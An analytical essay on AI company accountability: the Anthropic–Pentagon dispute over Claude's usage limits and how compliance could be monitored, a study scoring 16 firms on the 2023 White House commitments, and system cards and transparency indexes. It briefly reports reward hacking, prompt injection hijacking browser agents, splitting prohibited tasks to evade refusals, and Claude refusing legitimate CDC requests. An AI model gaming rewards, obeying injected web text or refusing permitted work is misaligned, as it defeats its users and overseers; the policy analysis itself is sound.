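OpenAI announced a separate agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026, as the department broke with Anthropic. OpenAI said it had accepted all lawful uses but kept "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance and against directing autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told employees that the agreed "safety layer" was "safety theater", according to a press report in the court record. He was giving his opinion of a competitor, not reporting a test of the safeguards.

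### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits for some time before objecting to them. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

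Amodei supported the limit on lethal autonomous warfare because he thought Claude was not reliable enough for it and a mistake could be grave. On the surveillance limit, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. In an email of 15 January he said the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, not from "second-guessing" the department's operational expertise. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

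Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and Claude's capabilities "exquisite", but said other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, he said, he would either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

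At 3:47 p.m. that day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers later described a narrower ban to the court, under which contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department.

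The department's formal justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. Michael argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also objected that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations and that its leaders had questioned a use of Claude during one. He later said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. If so, his complaint is reasonable, because an officer in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a software company to answer.

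The court record gave much less support to the claim about sabotage. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The alleged questioning of an operation was a remark by an unnamed executive to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. Two days after writing the memo, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but said the department was free to choose another supplier.

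A month later, a different court reached the opposite result. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that Hegseth had made two designations under two statutes, and the company challenged the second in the federal appeals court in Washington. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the judges upheld that designation by two to one on 25 September. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, partly because its built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

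Lin had considered one such case, in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin saw this as an ordinary product fault. The appeals court majority was more worried that a supplier's restrictions could interfere with the government's work. At a hearing in May, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". But the government had conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models. Unpredictability is therefore a better reason to test every supplier's models than to exclude only one. At the same hearing, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, called the label "a spectacular overreach".

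On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling exposed US firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not much to base a forecast on. Until the court acts, the designation it upheld keeps Claude out of the department's systems.

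### Who could check a limit inside a classified system

Anthropic went to court over two limits that it had no way to monitor. Lin found that the limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic could neither enforce them through technology nor see the Pentagon's prompts. The military version of Claude includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic would probably not have known even if the Pentagon had broken both limits every day, so the lack of a known violation is almost no evidence of compliance.

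The government holds the records that could settle the matter. An inspector general with the right clearances could examine the prompts and their risk scores, then publish how many prompts they reviewed and how many broke a limit. A small random sample would not be enough to detect rare violations. If one prompt in 10,000 broke a limit, a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have only about a 10% chance of finding a violation, and would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. It would be more efficient to start with the prompts with the highest risk scores and add a random sample to catch violations the monitor missed.

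Even complete prompt logs might not show a violation. Suppose an analyst asks Claude to rank possible targets, and another program passes the list to a weapon that fires without further approval. Claude's logs would show only the ranking. The reviewer would also need the weapon's records, showing who approved each strike and how long they took. The contract would need definitions that two reviewers could apply in the same way. For example, it would have to specify whether a person approving a target every ten seconds makes the weapon any less autonomous, and whether searching data bought from a broker counts as surveillance.

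Several others could do part of this work. Cloud providers and contractors run some of the systems, but they depend on the Pentagon for business. Congressional committees can demand classified briefings but would struggle to review large numbers of prompts. AI companies could ask for access for their own employees with security clearances, but the department would have to agree, and it might think the supplier was using them to supervise operations. The inspector general is the most credible candidate in theory, but the department refused that office access to the tracking tool for its civilian-harm plan, though the tool was much less sensitive than targeting records.

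A company can also train a model to refuse prohibited requests. Refusals don't depend on anyone reading logs, and an outside tester with access to the model could measure them by sending it such requests. But a user can split a prohibited task into harmless-looking parts, and the model may also refuse legitimate work. Refusing legitimate work is the kind of interference that worried the appeals court, so the military may be least willing to accept the limits that are easiest to verify.

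### Should companies set limits at all?

The case for removing the limits rests on democratic control. Voters elect the president and Congress to decide how the country fights and can vote them out, but they don't elect the head of an AI company. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to an important supplier keeping control over lawful military uses, because this makes operations uncertain. If five suppliers each set their own limits, commanders must also remember five sets of rules, any of which a company might reinterpret during a war.

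This argument is strong against a supplier that wants to approve individual operations but weaker against limits that both sides agree to before signing, because the government can read the terms and buy from someone else. Hegseth himself said he had many other vendors to choose from.

Those who want companies to keep limits argue that the developer has seen how its model fails, and that a manufacturer that believes its product is unsafe for a task has good reason not to sell it for that task. Another argument is based on free expression. The *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the California case, argues that the First Amendment protects a company's choice of safeguards for its model.

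The most serious objection to an "any lawful use" clause is that it gives the public little protection beyond the limits the department already chooses to observe. No US statute bans autonomous weapons, and the main restraint on them is the department's own directive, which a future secretary could rewrite. The department's lawyers are also the first to interpret the law, often in secret. The department counted no civilian casualties from its strikes on alleged drug boats, because it did not regard the dead as civilians.

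But company limits are not a reliable substitute, because all four companies relaxed theirs within about two years, under commercial pressure and without consulting the public. Even Anthropic, which accepted serious losses to keep two limits, had already dropped most of its others. Congress could write the two disputed limits into law and give an inspector access to the records needed to check compliance. This would answer the objection that companies are making decisions that belong to elected officials, and it would prevent a supplier or defence secretary from removing the limits alone.

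## The 2023 White House AI commitments and the scoring of 16 companies

AI companies limit what customers may do with their models, but they have also made promises about their own conduct, including eight to the White House in 2023. The White House created no way to check whether the companies kept those eight promises, so Wang and colleagues tried to check two years later.

### What the companies promised

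The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the eight commitments. The companies would:

1. Test models by red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company deliberately try to make a model cause harm.
2. Share information about risks, and about attempts to get around safeguards, with other companies and governments.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models against theft by outsiders or staff.
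4. Give outsiders an incentive to find and report flaws.
5. Help people recognise AI-made audio and images, for example through watermarks.
6. Publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for.
7. Prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with major problems such as cancer and climate change.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

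Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Few of the September signatories were likely to build anything that powerful. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September text, instead covers models more powerful than the best one the company had already produced. Both definitions leave out some new models. Under the September text, for example, a company could release a new model slightly weaker than its best one without having promised to red-team it.

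Soon after the first round of commitments, Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text does not specify how red-teaming results should affect a decision to release a model. A company could therefore find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still have kept its promise to test. They also noted that the fifth commitment leaves out AI-written text, which can be used for disinformation.

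Only the sixth commitment requires companies to publish reports on their models. The companies said they intended to keep all eight commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. The US government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the companies' commitments.

### How the researchers scored the companies

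Wang and colleagues took each of their 30 yes-or-no indicators from the White House's wording. Each commitment yielded between two indicators (rewards for reporting flaws) and seven (public reporting). The 16 companies therefore received 480 scores in total.

They then collected each company's main documents, such as technical reports, safety frameworks and blog posts. To find anything they had missed, they used a script to search Perplexity, an AI search engine, for actions the company had taken since the start of 2023 that might fit each indicator. They read the pages it linked to rather than relying on its answers. For indicators about a particular model, they scored the company's flagship model at the end of 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

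The two scorers gave a source and a quotation for each answer. When they disagreed, all four researchers discussed the case until they settled on a score. They also wrote more specific criteria as disagreements came up. This probably made the final scores more consistent, but it means they set some of the rules after seeing the evidence.

Wang and colleagues give two different standards for the promise to empower trust and safety teams, which is part of the seventh commitment. In the main text of their study, a company can meet the standard with a named team that has either resources or authority, but the scoring criteria in the appendix require both.

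Only Google and Inflection earned the point. Google wrote that its Trust and Safety team carried out ethics reviews and impact assessments before launches. Inflection wrote that its safety team could block malicious users and put safeguards in place. The recorded reasons cover the teams' authority but not their staff numbers or budgets, so it is doubtful that either company met the stricter version in the appendix. Inflection's statement also dates from 2023, so it does not show that the team still had this power at the end of 2024.

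OpenAI received a zero because it had described a Safety and Security Committee but no trust and safety team. Microsoft's and Cohere's councils on responsible AI did not count either. The researchers had reason to be strict, since a committee of executives may do quite different work from a team that handles abuse every day. But Inflection passed with only a "safety team", so some of the 14 zeros may reflect what companies call their teams more than how much power the teams have.

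### What the scores were

OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%). Wang and colleagues' paper gives the average score as 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results, while its page on the proceedings website gives 52%. The scores in the full table add up to 256 of 480 points, which confirms the 53.3% figure.

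| Commitment | Number of indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The study gives two average scores for model weights because of Palantir. The abstract reports 17%, with 11 companies on zero. In the full table, Palantir has all three points because the researchers did not consider it a developer of frontier models, which raises the average to 23% and leaves 10 companies on zero. The lower figure is the better guide because Palantir did not get its points for protecting model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each had two of the three points, and Amazon and Google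 each had one.

Companies that signed earlier scored higher. The first seven averaged 69%, and the next eight averaged 45%. The first group signed less than two months before the second, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. This is largely the same gap as the one between early and later signatories, because the first seven companies to sign were the six members and Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, below the average for the second round of signatories. This suggests that signing early made little difference in itself, though one company is weak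 evidence.

Forum membership also raised scores directly, because it earned all six members two points for sharing information. This explains little of the gap between members and non-members, which narrows only from 34 to 30 percentage points without those two indicators. It is harder to say whether the Forum improved its members' conduct, because they build some of the most closely watched models and would probably publish more about safety than other companies even if the Forum did not exist.

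### What a zero can mean

A zero can mean that a company did not do the work, kept it secret, or disclosed it in too little detail. Nine companies got a zero for internal red-teaming, but at least five of them (Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection and Salesforce) had described some, and Salesforce had reported 19 internal exercises. These companies lost the point because they had not shown that the tests covered misuse, societal risks and national security. That is a fair reading of the commitment, but a reader who saw only the scores might conclude that more than half the signatories never tested their own models.

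Some companies received points for promises that did not apply to them. Eight companies received all four points for marking audio and images this way, Palantir received three points on model weights, and Amazon received one because its model made no audio. These account for 36 of the 256 points awarded. Excluding those items lowers the average from 53% to just under 50%. Palantir's score falls from 47% to 30%, because half of its points were for promises that did not apply to it.

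Meta received zeros for protecting the weights of its Llama models, even though it lets anyone download them. The commitment covers unreleased weights, so Meta did have weights to protect before each release. But a thief would gain much less from stealing weights that Meta was about to give away.

Some zeros come from how Wang and colleagues divided the text of the commitments. The fourth commitment lets a company either set up a new reward scheme for people who report flaws or add AI to an existing one. They scored these options as two indicators, so a company that chose one got only half marks even though it had kept the commitment. If either option earned full marks, the average for this commitment would rise from 34% to 50%.

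The indicator for red-teaming coverage is also based on the July text, which lists five areas of risk that every company should test. In the September text, companies commit to give attention to those areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The companies that signed in September were therefore scored against a stricter promise than the one they made.

### What a point can mean

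A company could earn points for things it would have done anyway. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, a newsletter article on the first round, remarked that the companies might already be following most of the pledges. In support of this, two of Meta's points rest on 2022 pages about climate research and a course on AI, and Salesforce's point for protecting children rests on a 2019 page.

Every company earned one point for describing its model's capabilities, which it has to do to attract customers, and another for belonging to a US government consortium on AI safety. These were two of Apple's four points. The study has no record of what each company did before it signed, so the scores cannot show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour.

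A point may also reflect very little work. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, an event shared with other developers. Salesforce reported two external exercises of its own but got a zero because it gave too few details. The researchers also gave credit for a good step even if the company's other actions undermined it. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

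The researchers did not always apply their criteria evenly. They gave OpenAI the point for reporting on societal risks, citing its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and of effects on different industries. They denied Meta the same point because it had not covered fairness and bias, although it had reported on similar weapons risks. OpenAI may have deserved the point on other evidence, but the reason they gave does not show that it met the criterion. A general statement that only necessary staff had access was enough to earn Google the point for restricting access to model weights. Cohere made a similar statement about its cloud systems but got a zero because it did not mention weights.

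Wang and colleagues published the reasons for all 480 scores, so anyone can find such problems. A few doubtful points would not close the gap between OpenAI and Apple, but they could easily reorder the companies in the middle of the table, where several are one or two points apart.

### How much the weights matter

Each indicator counts equally, so a commitment has more weight in the total score if its text divides into more indicators. Public reporting makes up 23% of the score and rewards for reporting flaws make up 7%, although nobody decided that public reporting was three times as important.

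Suppose a company earns all seven points for public reporting and all four for marking AI-made media. It also earns three of four for research on societal risks, two of four for sharing information and two of three for helping with society's greatest challenges. It earns nothing for red-teaming, protecting model weights or rewarding reports of flaws. Its total is 18 of 30 points, or 60%.

If each commitment counts equally instead, the company's score is the average of 100%, 100%, 75%, 50%, 67% and three zeros, which is 49%. The company drops from above the real average to slightly below it, although it has done nothing differently. A worried customer would probably most want to know that the company showed no evidence of testing or securing its models, but couldn't learn this from either score.

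The choice of weighting matters less for the real companies. If each commitment counts equally, the average falls from 53% to 49% and Microsoft overtakes Google, but OpenAI stays first, Apple stays last and the six Forum members still lead. The ranking could shift more if someone gave most of the weight to severe risks, which would be reasonable but would have to be justified separately.

### Other reviews of the same promises

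In July 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done to meet the commitments, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, public reporting and rewards for outsiders. The later scores show a broadly similar pattern, although companies did comparatively well on public reporting.

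Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published around the same time, relied partly on Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work. He thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For instance, Google, Microsoft and Meta offered rewards for reporting flaws but excluded jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). A yes-or-no score hides this kind of weakness, and all three companies earned points for their schemes.

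Both reviews found that Meta and Microsoft did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments name this risk. Meta told Transformer that it did not test for self-replication specifically but did assess autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to it. That assessment only partly substitutes for the test Meta promised.

Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI's reward scheme excluded problems with the company's models, while Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI a point for including them. Wang and colleagues cited evidence from 2023, which cannot show that OpenAI changed the scheme after the Transformer article appeared, so at least one of the two accounts is probably wrong.

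Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week. A whistleblower told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues excluded press reports and scored OpenAI on a later model, so the report did not affect the company's full marks for red-teaming. Excluding press reports treats companies alike and keeps out rumours, but it also leaves out testimony from insiders, who are the most likely to know when a company's own account is misleading.

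The scores cover conduct only up to the end of 2024. Other schemes, such as indexes of model transparency and letter grades from expert panels, use different criteria, so their results do not update these scores. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) offers a comparison with a different pledge. It examined how 27 AI companies and platforms had carried out a 2024 accord on deceptive election content, and concluded that voluntary commitments were no substitute for enforceable regulation and outside oversight.

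### The researchers' defence and recommendations

Wang and colleagues accept that a company may have kept promises without publishing the evidence. They argue that judging companies by what they publish is still appropriate, because the companies made the commitments publicly and say they support transparency. They add that most could disclose more without losing anything. At least one company met each of the indicators on model weights, which suggests that companies can disclose some information without compromising security.

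This is a good defence of the study as a measure of public evidence, but a weaker one of its title's question, whether companies "make good" on their commitments, because seven of the eight commitments did not include a promise to publish proof. The researchers' main conclusion still holds despite the objection. If a careful search of hundreds of documents cannot establish whether a company kept a commitment, the public has little reason to rely on it.

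They make three recommendations for future commitments:

- Be precise: state the goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it.
- Fit the promise to the company: a firm that builds models should have different duties from one that mainly uses other firms' models.
- Let the public check: require, for example, a report six months after signing on what the company did for each commitment.

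The first two would remove many of the scoring problems, including Palantir's free points and the dispute over what counts as a trust and safety team. They would also make promises harder to negotiate, since a company may sign a vague text because it leaves room for interpretation.

For the third, the researchers praise a web page on which Anthropic lists its commitments and what it has done about each. Such a page makes an auditor's work much easier, but it is still a self-report. The researchers also want the six-month reports to clarify whether companies changed their behaviour. That would require each company to record what it was already doing on the day it signed, and to let someone else check the record.

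## Safety reports published with AI models

Most public evidence on how AI companies test their models comes from system cards, the reports they publish with new releases. (Google and xAI call them model cards.) The card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, two models from 2025, shows what a full one contains. Anthropic reported the safety tests it had run before release under its own safety framework, how the models handled requests that broke its usage policy, and whether they engaged in "reward hacking", or scoring well on a task by cheating. It also tested how safely they used computers and wrote code, and assessed them for signs of misalignment. Finally, it reported its decision to release Opus 4 under stricter protections than Sonnet 4. Auditors need to see such decisions because test results alone do not show whether anyone acted on them.

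Companies publish these cards partly to keep promises. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, identified three that Google had made. The first was the White House reporting commitment of July 2023. That October, Google agreed under a G7 code of conduct to report publicly on its systems' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised to be open about how it assesses risks and to explain how outsiders such as governments take part, though it could withhold details that were dangerous or commercially sensitive. None of the passages that Nolan and Kahn quote gives a deadline.

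### Late, thin and missing reports in 2025

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 without a model card, though it advertised the model as its most capable yet. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Gemini's head of product gave TechCrunch a different explanation, that Google considered the release "experimental", according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, about three weeks after the launch.

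In the first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised regular reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". By 9 May it had removed that sentence from the card's opening note. It published a longer technical report in late June.

Google was even slower to say who else had tested the model, and the public did not learn the name of any outside tester until five months after the launch. The first model card did not mention outside testing, and Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about the UK's AI Security Institute. On 28 April, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter from PauseAI that accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Google said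 it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK institute had been among the testers.

The charge that Google broke its commitments is stronger for outside testing than for timing. Google had promised to explain how outsiders take part, but it wrote only four words about the testers and didn't name them. The three-week delay is not a clear breach, because the commitment had no deadline. Still, a report published after people have started using a model can't help them decide whether to use it. The "experimental" label is a weak excuse, since anyone could already use the model. The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish the testers' names and the dates of their tests.

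OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, another model released in spring 2025, saying it was "not a frontier model". The wording of the White House commitment favors OpenAI's position, since it covers only models more powerful than the industry's best. But this lets the company decide which of its models are powerful enough to need a report. OpenAI had earlier published its safety report for Deep Research, a research tool, weeks after releasing the tool.

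Google planned to publish a full safety report only "once per model family". Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned on X that this could leave out versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model.

Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had also released no technical report for the model. Meta's report for Llama 2 had listed the kinds of harmful requests the company had considered, such as those involving terrorism or self-harm, but Meta published no such list for Llama 4.

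### Which companies improved

Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, publishing the model card with the release on 18 November 2025. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covered weapons information, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, as well as early work on misalignment. A comment on the AI blog thezvi welcomed the card's timing but complained that Google had still not named its outside testers. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for outside involvement only "where required or appropriate", so the company could use no outside testers and still follow it.

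Google also keeps a public list of its cards, which in late 2026 ran from the first Gemini to Gemini 4 Argon (13 October). The list is useful but can mislead an auditor. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the Gemini 2.5 Pro card 27 June 2025, which is when it was updated. An auditor measuring delays would need archived copies to find the original card of 16 April. On 23 November 2026 the list also had no separate entry for Gemini 4 Carbon, although outsiders had published test results for that model in October. Another card may cover the model, so the missing entry doesn't prove that Google failed to publish a report, but it is a reason to ask the company.

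Outside testing at xAI remained weak in 2026. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published in April, reported that the company had given unnamed third parties an early snapshot of the model to test its refusals. Most of the results in the card came from the final version. If xAI changed the model after the outside testing, the third parties' findings may not apply to the version it released.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts grade nine companies. Between the winter and summer editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The report criticised xAI for publishing no data on whether its models could carry out AI research.

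### Measuring timing and content

Four indicators cover most of what went wrong in these cases. The easiest to measure is the number of days between a model's release and its safety report, once the auditor has decided what counts as a release. That decision can be difficult even when nobody is hiding anything. For example, *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for the public on 9 July 2026, after a preview that it had limited to trusted partners at the US government's request. If auditors count from first public access, as the British lawmakers proposed, anyone can check the date.

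The second indicator compares the tests a company promised with the tests it reported. An auditor lists every test and risk rating in the company's safety framework, then looks for each one in the model's safety report. The missing item may be only a rating, such as the risk tiers that critics did not find in OpenAI's reports in 2026.

The third is whether someone else could repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues require the company to publish its code and prompts. This rule is clear, but it is strict for tests on biological weapons, where the prompts themselves may be dangerous. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting checklist for chemical and biological tests, lets the company instead give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in its report. A shared checklist would also make cards easier to compare. *Blueprints of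 Trust* (2025) points out that companies currently use different sections, metrics and categories of risk.

Finally, the auditor checks whether the company named its outside testers. Naming them lets others ask them what they found. The report is more useful if it also describes which version they tested and how much access they had.

The table applies the indicators to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model that Anthropic released in June 2026. It includes Google's 2025 card for comparison.

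| Indicator | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Days from release to report | 0 | About 21 |
| Tests promised and reported | Announcement promised a full alignment assessment; the card has one | Card promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon"; the longer report came in June |
| Methods that others could repeat | Partly: the card gives details such as how much effort the model used on a test | No published code and prompts for risk tests |
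| Outside testers named | At least one outside contributor: the Center for AI Safety, for a virology test | None at first, then unnamed "external testers" |

Anthropic's card does better on every row, but two of its entries need qualifying. Anthropic credited the Center for AI Safety for helping with a test only in a correction two days after publication, and such help is not an independent review of the model. In the same correction, Anthropic changed the effort level listed for Fable 5's best result on one benchmark from "max" to "high", so anyone who had tried to repeat that result from the first version would have used the wrong setting. Outsiders can see both changes because Anthropic published a list of its corrections.

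An auditor also has to check which version each result describes. Fable and Mythos have different safeguards. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for their successors also covers two versions. Fable 5.1 has extra protections against dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity, so a good result for Fable on those subjects might not hold for Mythos.

### Three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

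Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies' openness since 2023, partly to encourage them to share more. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover how a company built its model, the model itself, and what happens once people use it.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
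| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Same indicators, but companies submitted reports and could add new information |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 9 indicators unchanged, 36 altered and 55 new; 7 companies submitted reports |

The rise in 2024 was partly a result of the new method. Companies used their reports to publish information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and Wan and colleagues credit much of the improvement to these disclosures. The disclosures were a gain in openness, but companies made them because researchers asked, so they do not show that companies had become more open in their ordinary publications.

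Roughly two-thirds of the 17-point fall in 2025 comes from changes in which companies the researchers scored. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and their average fell by only five or six points, to 49. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22.

Even the smaller fall reflects changes in the scoring rules as well as in companies' conduct. In 2024 a company could earn a point by partly describing what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for in the later stages of development. Anthropic and Mistral also stopped submitting their own reports, so the researchers had to find the information themselves. Companies that prepare reports score about twice as high as those that don't, partly because they can disclose information that nobody else could find. The lack of a company report may therefore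 explain some of Mistral's drop from 55 to 18.

Scores rose at only two of the nine companies, by 31 points at IBM and 16 at Writer. The other seven companies' scores all fell, by about 14 points on average. Meta's fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI's from 49 to 35.

Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed. OpenAI named the provider of its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. These are selected examples, so they do not show how common such losses were. The share of contacted companies that submitted reports also fell, from 14 of 19 in 2024 to seven of 23 in 2025. Disclosure has therefore probably declined at most of the companies scored in both years, but by much less than the headline figures suggest.

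A high score is also weak evidence of safety, because only ten indicators in the 2025 edition concern the model's risks and the measures taken against them, while 34 concern the making of the model, including its training data and water use. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Only IBM described a risk test well enough for others to repeat it. Five companies named the outsiders they had hired to evaluate risks.

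### Agents without reports of their own

A system card usually describes a model, but people increasingly use models through agents, which can browse the web, write files or make purchases. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used agents, using information available through 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers published no internal safety results for 25 agents and no data from outside tests for 23.

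The card for the underlying model is not enough to show whether an agent is safe, because an agent's tools, memory and instructions can create dangers that the model alone does not have. For example, security researchers have shown that attackers can use malicious text on a web page to take control of a browser agent and make it carry out commands. A test in which the model only answers questions would probably miss this vulnerability.

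The researchers looked for 45 facts about each agent and found no public information for 198 of the 1,350 entries, or 15%. The gaps are concentrated in the entries on safety. For browser agents, 64% of the safety entries were empty, compared with 43% for chat agents. Browser agents also work with the least human supervision. Developers had published safety tests of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy.

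An AI Agent Index entry may give little information even when it is filled in. The entry for Google's Gemini app, for example, records outside testing by people Google did not name. Leon Staufer, who led the index's update, called the contrast between what companies publish about abilities and what they publish about safety "a weaker form of safety washing".

### Do longer reports mean safer conduct?

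The length of a safety report is by itself a poor guide to its quality. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), reviewers counted 17 pages in a later version of Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with eight on severe risks but only half a page on outside evaluations. Another company's technical report ran to 22 pages with nothing on safety tests. Completeness can also mislead. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard way of documenting tests, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of good testing. Its score covers only the documentation, so a company could document a badly designed test perfectly.

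There is good evidence that public scrutiny makes companies disclose more. When Wan and colleagues sent companies their draft scores, the companies clarified or added information on an average of 19 indicators, which raised the average score by almost ten points. Eight of the 13 companies now describe how they protect their models from theft, some of them in response to the index. Wang and colleagues had found no public information on this from most of the White House signatories, although the two groups of companies only partly overlap. Google published one model card three weeks late, but after months of criticism it published another on the day of the model's release.

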